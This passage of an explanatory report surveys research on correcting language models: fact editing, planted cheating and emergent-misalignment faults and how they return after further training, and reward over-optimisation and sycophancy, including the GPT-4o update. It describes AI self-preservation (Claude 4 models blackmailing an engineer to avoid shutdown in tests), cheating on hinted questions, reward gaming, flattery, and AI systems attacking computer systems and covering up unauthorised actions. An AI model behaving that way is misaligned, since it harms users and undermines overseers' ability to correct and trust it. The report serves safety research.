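Multiplying W′ by k* gives exactly v*. Any other key k gets the same change multiplied by its overlap with k*, which is k*ᵀk divided by k*ᵀk*. If the overlap is zero, as it ideally would be for the mayor of Boston, nothing changes. If a different wording produces a key with an overlap of 0.6, it gets 60 percent of the change, which may or may not be enough to make the new name the model's top prediction. The full method adjusts the formula to account for the keys the model commonly uses, which helps protect other facts.

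MEMIT extends the method to thousands of facts at a time and spreads the changes over several layers. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) describes AlphaEdit, a newer related method that restricts each change to directions that should not affect protected knowledge.

Researchers call the consequences of a changed fact ripple effects, and test for them by asking the model about related facts after an edit. For the New York example, they might ask these questions.

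| Question after the edit | Right answer | What the question checks |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the mayor of New York? | Zohran Mamdani | The edited fact |
| Who took over from Eric Adams at City Hall? | Zohran Mamdani | A new wording |
| In which country was New York's mayor born? | Uganda | A consequence |
| Which office does Zohran Mamdani hold? | Mayor of New York | The same fact in reverse |
| Who was mayor of New York in 2023? | Eric Adams | A past fact that is still true |
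| Who is the mayor of Boston? | Michelle Wu | A neighbouring fact |

The formula suggests why such tests are hard to pass. The question about Mamdani's office starts from the key for "Zohran Mamdani", which may have almost no overlap with the key that the software edited. The question about the mayor's birthplace uses a similar key, but the software chose v* only to make the model write a name, so later layers may not be able to use v* to look up where Mamdani was born.

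A wrong answer about the birthplace can also have other causes. The model may never have learned where Mamdani was born, or it may be bad at combining two facts even when it knows both, as in Qu's experiments. A fair test first checks that the model can answer each part separately, then puts the new fact in the context window and asks the combined question again. If the model answers "Uganda" with the fact in context but fails after the edit, the edit is probably the cause.

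### Undoing unrelated edits with a single mask

Several earlier studies found that ROME and MEMIT fail to update related facts. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) propose that this happens because the edits never overwrite the old fact. They edited three models using false statements from a standard collection, such as that Marie Curie discovered krypton instead of radium. After editing, the models almost never preferred the original answer.

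The researchers then looked for weights that all the edits depended on. They used 3,000 different edits to train a single mask, a list of positions in the edited matrix whose weights are set to zero. The mask had to make the original answer more probable than the edited one, remove few weights, and otherwise keep the model's output close to that of the unedited model. The table shows the results, in percent, of applying the mask to edits not used in its training.

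| Method and model | Weights removed from the edited layer | Original answer preferred again | Top prediction same as before the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0 | 82 | 77 |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0 | 79 | 72 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 68 | 66 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5 | 74 | 78 |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8 | 78 | 65 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9 | 70 | 60 |

In the paper, removing a small share of the weights, typically under 10 percent, reversed over 70 percent of unseen edits. The exception was ROME on Qwen2.5, where removing more weights reversed only 68 percent. The mask contains the positions of the weights to remove, not facts, so when it restores "radium" for an edit it was not trained on, the word must come from the rest of the model. This is strong evidence that the original facts survived the edits. Their survival is not very surprising, since ROME changes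 only one layer.

Holmov and colleagues also traced how the edits override the original answer. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer pushed the new answer about 35 times as strongly as it had pushed the original one. Later attention layers, which carry information from one word to another, then gave this signal far too much weight, while later feed-forward layers worked much as before. On average, the edited model gave the false answer a probability of 0.87, whereas the unedited model had given the true answer only 0.045. The mask eliminated the excess attention. Keeping it on while making new ROME edits reduced their success rate from 98 to 38 percent.

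The researchers conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress a fact without overwriting it. The evidence for this is good in GPT-2 XL, although the 38 percent of edits that still worked must have done so through some other mechanism. In Llama 3.2, the signal at the edited layer was only modestly stronger and the excess attention appeared much later. The researchers did not trace Qwen2.5 at all. The experiment measured whether the original answer returned, not whether consequences changed, so the link to ripple effects is an inference. The mask also did some damage, raising Llama 3.2's perplexity on ordinary text to 12.5, compared with 10.8 after the MEMIT edits alone and 9.5 before them. The results may not apply to SFT or RLHF, which change weights throughout a model.

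### Stored, recoverable or still in use

"The model still knows the old fact" can mean that the fact is stored in the weights, that someone could recover it, or that it still affects ordinary answers. Each meaning needs different evidence. If the old fact still affects ordinary answers, it must be stored somewhere, but it can remain stored without ever affecting an answer again.

The claim that a model stores a fact is the easiest to support and matters least to users. The traces of forgotten facts in O'Neill and colleagues' experiment are evidence only that the model still stored those facts.

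Whether someone can recover a fact depends on their tools. Holmov and colleagues needed access to the weights and thousands of edits whose original answers they knew, which rules out anyone using a chatbot through a website. They also cite earlier work in which specially written prompts made edited models return to the original fact without access to the weights. Some suppression is harder to undo. Clay and colleagues trained one model to avoid the right answer to their mathematics problem, then rewarded it for getting the problem right. Even with credit for intermediate steps, it never produced the answer in 128 attempts, though its average reward rose to about 0.6 because it had relearned part of the solution. Another method might still recover the answer, so this failure does not prove that it is gone.

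Developers most need to know how a correction affects ordinary answers, and direct questions can mislead them in both directions. Holmov and colleagues' edited models preferred the original fact in at most 7 percent of cases, so the old fact had little influence on the edited question, but it could still determine the answer to a related one. For example, a model is still using the old fact if it names Mamdani as mayor but gives the mayor's birthplace as Brooklyn, where Eric Adams was born. GPT-5 showed the reverse in the FinDendro test, where it often denied knowing an outcome and then gave it correctly.

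A correction about news should keep the old fact. Adams was mayor in 2023, and a model that has lost this will get the city's recent history wrong. The Curie and krypton example is a poor guide here because only one of its two answers was ever true. When an office changes hands, the correction has to attach each name to the right period, so the test questions need dates. The model should answer "Adams" for 2023 and "Mamdani" for 2026, and give the matching birthplace for each.

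## Whether corrections survive later training

Developers usually keep training a model after correcting an error in it. The next round may teach it mathematics or programming, and other companies may train an open model further for their own purposes. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiment, later updates erased many of the facts that a model had learned. Corrections to behaviour, such as training a model not to cheat or to admit when it has failed, sometimes last much better. How well a correction lasts depends a lot on how the developer made it and on whether the later training conflicts with it.

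### Planting a fault, correcting it and training again

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to misbehave, corrected it in several ways, and then trained it again to see how much of the misbehavior came back (*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*). They created the misbehavior themselves because measuring how much returns requires knowing how common it was before the correction.

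They first trained GPT-OSS-20B, the smaller of OpenAI's open models, to cheat on multiple-choice questions. Of the 2,000 training questions, four-fifths began with a hint pointing to a wrong option, such as a remark that an MIT researcher had given the answer as E, or a fragment of fake marking software. In the sample answers, the reasoning mentioned the hint partway through and ended with the wrong option.

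The team then gave the model 200 new questions, each with and without a hint. Among the questions the model answered correctly without the hint, they measured how often it switched to the wrong option with the hint. This cheating rate was 26.1 percent before the model was trained to cheat and 70.3 percent afterward.

To correct the fault, the team used SFT on 1,000 further questions with hints, each paired with sound reasoning and the right answer. This lowered the cheating rate to 5.9 percent. Further training of the corrected model raised the rate to 11.1 percent with 6,000 examples of reasoning unrelated to hints, and to 35.5 percent with 2,000 examples of the cheating itself.

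Retention was therefore 92 percent after the unrelated training and 54 percent after training on the fault. The relapse after unrelated training was also small in absolute terms. The model answered slightly more than half of the 200 questions correctly without a hint, so the increase from 5.9 to 11.1 percent amounts to about five questions. The increase is an average over three runs and probably real, but the fault remained far weaker than before the correction. Training on the fault is a much harsher test, though a company could do this by accident if it used carelessly collected data.

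### Corrections that affect only the first words

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can look like a complete correction while changing little beyond the first few words of its answers. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1 percent of its answers to a set of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Its base model, which nobody had trained to refuse, gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the same requests. When the researchers started the base model's answers with a refusal, that share fell to between 2 and 16 percent, depending on the wording. The base model had learned from ordinary text that people who begin by apologising seldom go on to do what was asked.

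Training can make a model appear safe by changing only how its answers begin. To check whether this happens, Qi and colleagues compared a chat model's next-token probabilities with its base model's at each position in harmful answers. The probabilities differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that.

Standard training gives a model little reason to change more than the opening words of its answers. People who write sample answers don't write ones that start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and once nearly all its answers to such requests open with a refusal, training rarely includes one that starts badly. Qi and colleagues argue that this makes the correction fragile, because a little further training can undo it by changing the opening words.

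They did not test corrections of facts, but those could have the same weakness. A model that has learned to reply "I am not sure" when asked who runs New York might still write "Mayor Eric Adams" in a letter, where that reply would make no sense.

Newer methods can affect more of the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes training in stages that made unsafe words less likely throughout a response. Between the 20th and the 100th token, this staged training had 2.7 times the effect of standard DPO. Its effect on later tokens also helped the models recover from a bad start, but that is different from a correction surviving further training.

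### Practising recovery from half-finished bad answers

He and colleagues built on Qi's finding with a method called PEARL, short for Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning, which trains the model to recover after an answer has begun to go wrong. A model trained only on good answers has not practised recovering from bad ones, and the researchers cite older work on imitation learning that makes a similar point.

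For each question, the faulty model writes 50 answers, and the software keeps those that cheat. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model being corrected answers the question from the beginning and also continues cheating answers that the software has cut off at a random point within the first 256 tokens. The cut might come, for example, just after the reasoning mentions the hint. A continuation gets a reward of 1 if it reaches the right answer and −1 if it ends on the hinted option. Training adjusts the weights based only on the words the model adds, so the model is not trained to write the bad opening.

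The model writes four continuations from each starting point. As in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, the software compares each reward with the group's average, but it also divides the difference by the spread of the rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here r_i is the reward for continuation i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Once a fault has become rare, answers written from the beginning usually all get the same reward, so ordinary reinforcement learning gets no training signal from them. But if one of four continuations from a half-finished cheating answer recovers, the rewards are 1, −1, −1 and −1, with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87. The recovery then gets +1.73 and the others −0.58, which still gives the model a training signal.

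The table shows the cheating rate, in percent, of GPT-OSS-20B after different corrections. GRPO is reinforcement learning of the same kind without the half-finished answers. "SFT on recoveries" uses the half-finished answers without reinforcement learning, so the model learns from ready-made text that returns to the right answer.

| Correction | Right after correction | After 6,000 unrelated examples | After 500 examples of cheating | After 2,000 examples of cheating |
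|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9 | 11.1 | 7.5 | 35.5 |
| SFT on recoveries | 8.4 | Not reported | 9.5 | 35.4 |
| GRPO | 6.6 | 12.4 | 9.4 | 36.3 |
| PEARL | 2.0 | 4.1 | 5.8 | 21.8 |

Models trained with only one half of the method, either SFT on recoveries or GRPO, relapsed as far as models trained with plain SFT. Rewarding the model for recovering from a bad start on its own seems to help. PEARL also preserved the model's ability to answer questions without hints. Even so, training on 2,000 examples of cheating brought the rate most of the way back to the original model's 26.1 percent.

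The correction made with plain SFT outlasted the one made with PEARL in one setting, when the team repeated the cheating experiment on the smaller Qwen3-4B. After 500 examples of cheating, both corrected versions cheated about 7.5 percent of the time, but after 2,000 examples the SFT version cheated less. He and colleagues attribute this to the SFT data, which dealt directly with the hints that set off the fault. Unrelated training had little effect on either version, raising the rate from 3.9 to 4.5 percent after SFT and from 1.6 to 4.0 percent after PEARL.

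After GRPO alone, this smaller model still cheated 74.8 percent of the time, and its accuracy on questions without hints fell to 25.1 percent, compared with 49.7 percent after PEARL. Running SFT before GRPO fixed the cheating but left accuracy at 40.8 percent.

An outdated answer to a known question, such as who is mayor of New York, resembles the cheating fault in that the developer can write examples that target it directly. A habit of denying recent events has no single trigger, so it is closer to the second fault that He and colleagues planted.

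### A fault without a trigger

Training a model on code with hidden security flaws can make it behave badly in conversations unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In one experiment, He and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on 6,000 examples of such code. The model then gave harmful answers to eight open-ended prompts 29.5 percent of the time. For instance, when a user said they were bored, it might suggest taking expired medicines.

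No hint sets off this fault, so the team could not write examples that targeted one. Instead, they corrected the models using 500 general questions with safe, helpful answers written by Claude Opus 4.6. They then trained the corrected models on insecure code again. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers, and its first row shows the result of training the original model on the same code.

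| Model | Before more insecure code | After 2,000 examples | After 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, never faulty | 1.5 | 13.3 | 26.5 |
| Corrected with SFT | 3.8 | 7.2 | 14.8 |
| Corrected with SFT, then GRPO | 3.2 | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| Corrected with SFT, then PEARL | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

PEARL's advantage is much larger here than for cheating. All the corrected models also resisted the insecure code better than the original model did, so besides removing most of the fault, the corrections gave some protection against its return.

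PEARL may have done better than GRPO because it lets the model write up to three times as many answers. When GRPO was allowed the same number, it relapsed to 1.5 percent after 18,000 examples and PEARL to 0.1 percent. GPT-4o mini also both supplied the rewards and judged the final answers, so the model may have learned to write answers that GPT-4o mini rates highly. With a different judge, a large Qwen model, the SFT version's rate before further training was 8.3 percent, about twice the rate in the table, but PEARL's rate never exceeded 1.4 percent. The ranking therefore looks more dependable than the exact rates.

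Training on the 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples barely affected this fault. The share of harmful answers fell from 3.6 to 0.9 percent in the SFT version and stayed below 1 percent in the other versions.

Both faults came from a few thousand training examples. Outdated knowledge of the news comes from pretraining, which uses far more text, so it may be harder to correct permanently.

### The pull of pretraining

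Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that corrections are fragile because developers use so little data for them compared with pretraining. They call a model's tendency to return to its earlier behaviour elasticity. Their argument treats a language model as a program for compressing text. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it needs to store it, so the next-token loss also measures compression. Under some simplifying assumptions, a small amount of new training changes the model's fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to the size of that dataset:

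$$\Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_\theta \,\|\, P_{D_i}) \;\propto\; \frac{1}{|D_i|}$$

The left side is the change in the distance between the model's probabilities and those of dataset i, and |D_i| is the size of the dataset. Ji and colleagues compare this to a stiff spring and a weak one joined end to end. The weak spring, like the smaller dataset, changes more when the pair is pulled. The pretraining text for Olmo 3 is about 130 times as large as the post-training data for the whole model family, so by this rule further training would disturb the effects of post-training roughly 130 times as much as those of pretraining.

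However, the proof assumes the model learned all the datasets together. Developers train on them one after another, and the toy model of the two mayors showed that later training can damage what the model learned earlier. The rule is therefore more useful as an illustration of what might happen than as a forecast.

Ji and colleagues tested two predictions. The first, called resistance, is that a model moves back towards its earlier state more easily than away from it. They fine-tuned three Llama models in three steps and saved a version after each. They then trained earlier versions on the answers of later ones, and vice versa. Training later versions on earlier versions' answers gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though in one the losses were almost equal, at 0.1719 and 0.1721. A later version had already trained on all the data behind the earlier version's answers, which might explain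 the lower loss even if models have no tendency to return to their pretrained state.

The second prediction, rebound, is that a more thoroughly corrected model reverts faster. The team trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of positive film reviews, then on up to 2,000 negative ones. They repeated the experiment with safe and unsafe answers. Models that had seen more positive or safe examples did better at first, but dropped faster and ended up worse after the opposite training. The effect was stronger in larger models, up to 7 billion weights, and in versions of a small model that had more pretraining.

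PEARL's results do not fit this pattern well, since on GPT-OSS-20B the most thoroughly corrected model relapsed the least. Both findings can be true because Ji and colleagues added more examples of the same kind, while He and colleagues changed the training method. Rebound is therefore a risk of adding many similar examples, but it does not necessarily follow every correction. Ji and colleagues also produced rebound only by training on opposite examples, so they did not show that unrelated training would cause it.

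Elasticity might still explain why unrelated training had different effects on the two planted faults. The original GPT-OSS-20B, without either planted fault, cheated 26.1 percent of the time but gave harmful answers only 1.5 percent of the time. Drifting back towards those rates would increase cheating and reduce harmful answers, as happened in the versions corrected with SFT. This is only one possible explanation of two results. If it is right, outdated news is an unfavourable case for correction, because the model would drift back towards the outdated answer.

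*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) tries to put the theory to practical use. It suggests that the pull comes mainly from training examples whose target answers differ most from what the corrected model would predict. These examples change the weights the most. A developer might then protect a correction by choosing later training examples more carefully.

### Habits that later training does not reward

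Much of the training that follows a correction neither rewards nor penalizes it. For example, reinforcement learning on mathematics rewards right answers, and the reward usually does not depend on whether the model admits that an attempt has failed. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to such admissions during this kind of training. They used a puzzle in which the model must combine four numbers to reach a target, so a program can check every answer. They first used SFT to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B to say when it had failed. Then they ran 300 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct solutions, and repeated this 20 times from the same starting point.

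The 20 resulting models solved between 34 and 49 percent of the problems, but the share of their failures that they admitted ranged from 26 to 90 percent. The average was 63 percent, compared with 68 percent before the reinforcement learning. Half of the models admitted failure more often than before, and half less often. The training therefore made the outcome of any single run very hard to predict, but it did not consistently reduce how often models admitted failure.

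Tiny differences changed the result. The order in which a computer adds up numbers affects the last digits of the sum, and changing only that order made the rate of admissions vary from 19 to 85 percent. In another test, the team saved a model halfway through training and continued from that point ten times with different random choices. The final rates ranged from 11 to 88 percent, the widest range in eight such tests.

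Feng and colleagues tested whether admitting failure was a special case by teaching the model to write "Thanks for the question." The habit survived reinforcement learning far better when it followed a clear rule. In one version, nothing in the prompt indicated when to use the phrase, and its frequency after reinforcement learning varied from 0 to 90 percent between runs. In the other, the model had to use the phrase after one marker and leave it out after another. All 20 runs followed this rule perfectly halfway through training, and 19 still did at the end.

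This matters for models that learn to express doubt about recent events. Models estimate their own cutoffs poorly, so the seemingly clear rule "Say you are unsure about anything after your cutoff" may be as loose in practice as the first version of the phrase.

Developers can reward admissions directly, but this works only while the model still makes some, because feedback cannot reinforce something the model never writes. They can also use the penalty from the RLHF objective, which keeps a model close to its starting point. Feng and colleagues applied this penalty only to failed answers. In the small model, the standard deviation of the admission rate between runs fell from 18.9 to 8.9 points, but the model became somewhat worse at solving problems. In a model with 7 billion weights, the standard deviation fell from 28 to 9 points, and the solution rate rose by about 7 points.

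Differences between runs were not as large in smaller tests on Gemma and Phi models, and a number puzzle is very different from ordinary conversation. Researchers are only beginning to explain why some habits spread during training and others fade. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure the training pressures responsible. For now, a developer who has shown that a correction survived one training run still has to test whether it survives the next.

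### Faults that pass from one model to the next

A correction may also have to carry over to a new model. Developers often use an existing model, called the teacher, to write the SFT examples for its successor, and these examples can pass on the teacher's faults. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied this in Google's Gemini. One of the faults was confusion about the date, which is probably related to Gemini 3's responses denying that the year was 2025.

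Removing the training examples that show the fault often fails to correct it. Engels and Nanda found small sets of prompts for which the date confusion disappeared when a different teacher model wrote the answers, but not when the prompts were left out of the training data. They do not know exactly which features of the remaining text carry the fault. Good habits in the teacher also tend to pass to later models, so correcting the teacher may work better than cleaning up its answers afterwards.

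### Training on reasons instead of examples alone

The best evidence that corrections can generalize beyond their training examples comes from Anthropic. In tests with fictional scenarios, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to correct this in Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22 percent of cases on average across three such tests.

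The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a similar temptation and did not give in, but this lowered the rate only to 15 percent. They then generated new answers to the same kind of scenario, with the AI also explaining its values and why it was refusing, and the rate fell to about 3 percent. When they used nearly three times as much of this data (85 million tokens), the rate fell to about 1 percent.

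Another set of examples did equally well with 3 million tokens. In these, Claude advised a user who faced an ethical dilemma, but Claude was under no temptation itself and used no tools. The model trained on them also did best on an automated audit for many kinds of misbehaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the final step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to match its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the rate was 19 percent.

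Kutasov and colleagues think Claude's original fault came from safety training that consisted mostly of ordinary chats, so that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had absorbed in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AI. This resembles Ji and colleagues' idea of a pull towards pretraining, but Kutasov's team changed what the model would fall back on by training a base model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well. This lowered the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail.

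The model also learned the constitution's contents better from the documents than from the same material written as questions and answers. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that this is because a model usually learns facts from documents, while chat examples mainly teach it how to use those facts. Park and colleagues found that models learned poorly from whole news articles, so the document format alone cannot explain the difference. Anthropic's documents covered the same principles many times in different ways, which makes them more like O'Neill and colleagues' varied examples than like a single news report.

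To test whether the gains would last, the team gave four versions of a smaller Claude model further reinforcement learning. Those that had trained on the constitution kept their advantage throughout. However, this further training also rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed in the same direction as the correction and was a much easier test than He and colleagues' training on unrelated or opposite examples. Anthropic has used these methods in its released models since Claude Opus 4.5, which never resorted to blackmail in these tests. That is some evidence that the gains can survive a full training process, but Anthropic improved its safety training in other ways at the same time.

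Corrections designed by AI systems can also generalize beyond their training examples. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods to correct ten faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. The tests did not measure whether the corrections would survive later training.

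Anthropic's own staff do not regard the problem as solved. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This judgement is general and comes from a statement of research plans, but it agrees with much of what Kutasov and colleagues found. Training on their first 10,000 examples, which closely resembled the test, removed only about a third of the misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios of that kind, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Lindsey adds that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed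 to take.

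## When a correction creates a different error

A correction that lasts can still do harm if it replaces the old error with a new one, called a shifted error. Full Fact may have seen this when Grok withdrew a remark it had invented and attributed to Zohran Mamdani, then denied that he was mayor of New York. Developers can cause shifted errors by training a model on a score that only roughly matches what they want, or by rewarding answers because people like them. A rule can also cover more cases than its writer intended, and a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" encourages guessing. But post-training also removes many errors without any sign of such a shift.

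### When a higher score stops meaning a better answer

If a developer keeps training a chat model to raise its score from a reward model, the chat model eventually gains more from the reward model's mistakes than from better answers. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how it develops in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human raters, because asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's choices, used the smaller models to improve a language model's answers, and then had the large model score the results. The scores from the small models kept rising, but the score from the large model, which counted as the true one, peaked and then fell.

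One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The improvement in the true score followed the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and the model's ordinary ones. α reflects how useful the reward model is at first, and β reflects how quickly its mistakes outweigh that usefulness. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with β log d in place of βd.

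Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 (both invented). For best-of-n sampling, d² equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives these results.

| Answers to choose from | d | True improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 150 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3.0 | 0.75 |

The best of 22,000 answers, as judged by the reward model, is no better than the best of six.

Random error in the reward model explains only part of this. If the score were the true quality plus random noise with the same spread, an answer that scored 4 points above average would, on average, be only 2 points better. Selecting for higher scores would then bring half the expected gain, but it would never make the answers worse. Gao and colleagues therefore conclude that the decline must have another cause. For instance, a reward model may have learned that detailed answers tend to be better, and so give its highest score to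 an answer full of invented details.

In the researchers' experiments, penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point did not solve the problem. The penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier, and the true score at any given distance from the starting model was no higher with the penalty than without it. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. A developer would still need an independent measure to find where the true score peaks, because the reward model's score keeps rising after that point.

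More human comparisons make the reward model safer to train on, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models, using a reward model with 70 billion weights in place of people and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best possible improvement follows approximately

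$$\Delta \propto \sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds log M, further training brings no benefit and may do harm. In this simple form, 500 times as many comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raise the ceiling by only about 40 percent. The pattern held when the researchers added enough noise to change a third of the labels, though the fit was looser. They selected among answers that a model had already written and did not retrain the model, so the formula can't tell a developer exactly when to stop. It does suggest that a small batch of ratings justifies only a small change to a model.

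### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In a well-known example, an update meant to improve ChatGPT's personality made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have. OpenAI released the update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

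The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under an answer. A thumbs-down often reveals a real mistake, but users also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

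This differs a little from the curve that Gao and colleagues found. OpenAI added a second score, which diluted the first, and did not describe pushing one score too far.

The new model did well in OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, and the user trial was unlikely to catch it because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that probably helped to cause the fault. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the good test results than to these impressions and released the model, which it later said was "the wrong call".

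By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began returning to the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Restoring the old weights removed the flattery, but it also removed whatever the update had improved.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let people choose among several personalities. In its longer account of 2 May, it said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems such as deception, invented facts and personality as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and to announce changes it had previously considered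 too small to mention. Both accounts come from OpenAI itself, and neither measures the effects of the individual changes separately, so exactly how much the thumbs data contributed to the fault is unknown.

### Whether human ratings teach models to agree

The explanation that people reward agreement comes from research that predates the GPT-4o update. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed human preferences that Anthropic had collected for training. They described each pair of answers by 23 features and estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices. Other things being equal, raters somewhat preferred answers that matched the user's beliefs, but they also favoured truthful answers.

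The effect looks weaker in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a newer analysis from Meta by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026). They count agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim calls for correction, because agreeing with a user who is right is good behaviour. They examined three collections of human choices, including HH-RLHF, which Sharma and colleagues had used. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers than the less agreeable one.

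| Collection | All claims | Correct factual claims | Wrong claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Raters often favoured agreement because the user was right. The most important exception is Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote on answers to their own questions. Those voters strongly preferred agreeable answers even when their claims about morals or relationships were wrong. Their votes resemble ChatGPT's thumbs data more closely than paid raters' judgements do, which fits OpenAI's explanation. Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries to study differences in values, showed almost no such preference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on the data. Even a preference for justified agreement might teach a model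 to agree more generally.

Replacing human raters with a language model does not remove the risk. The same researchers asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. For social harmony, Claude wrote that the grader should reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The team then trained a small Llama model with 20 sets of instructions that emphasised a value and 20 that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 steps, models trained with instructions emphasising a value agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 36.9 percent for the opposite instructions and 37.9 percent for neutral ones. The difference appeared for all 20 values and grew during training, but it was small, and the team had picked values likely to produce it. When the team chose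 20 values at random, some raised sycophancy and others lowered it.

Training a model to sound friendlier can have a larger effect. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had chatbot answers from real conversations rewritten in a warmer style that was meant to preserve their content. They then used SFT to train five models on the rewritten conversations, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1. The models' error rates rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. When the user stated a wrong belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the warm models' error rates were 11 percentage points higher than the originals'.

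To check whether any change of style would do this, the team trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Their error rates changed by between +3 and −13 points, so most of the added errors probably came from the warmth. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model dropped 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A developer who checked for side effects only with those tests would have missed most of the problem. The warm models' error rates also rose more when users said they were sad, and standard test questions don't include such statements.

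Memory features can introduce the same fault without any training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of an invented user before a message designed to elicit inappropriate agreement with that user. Such agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7 points. The rise was 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect, so the extra text alone did not cause the rise. Real notes are often sparser and further from the question, and the effect was smaller when a long conversation came between the profile and the message. Still, developers who add saved notes to stop a chatbot from forgetting its users have a reason to test whether the notes make it agree with them too readily.

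### Whether feedback teaches models to mislead their raters

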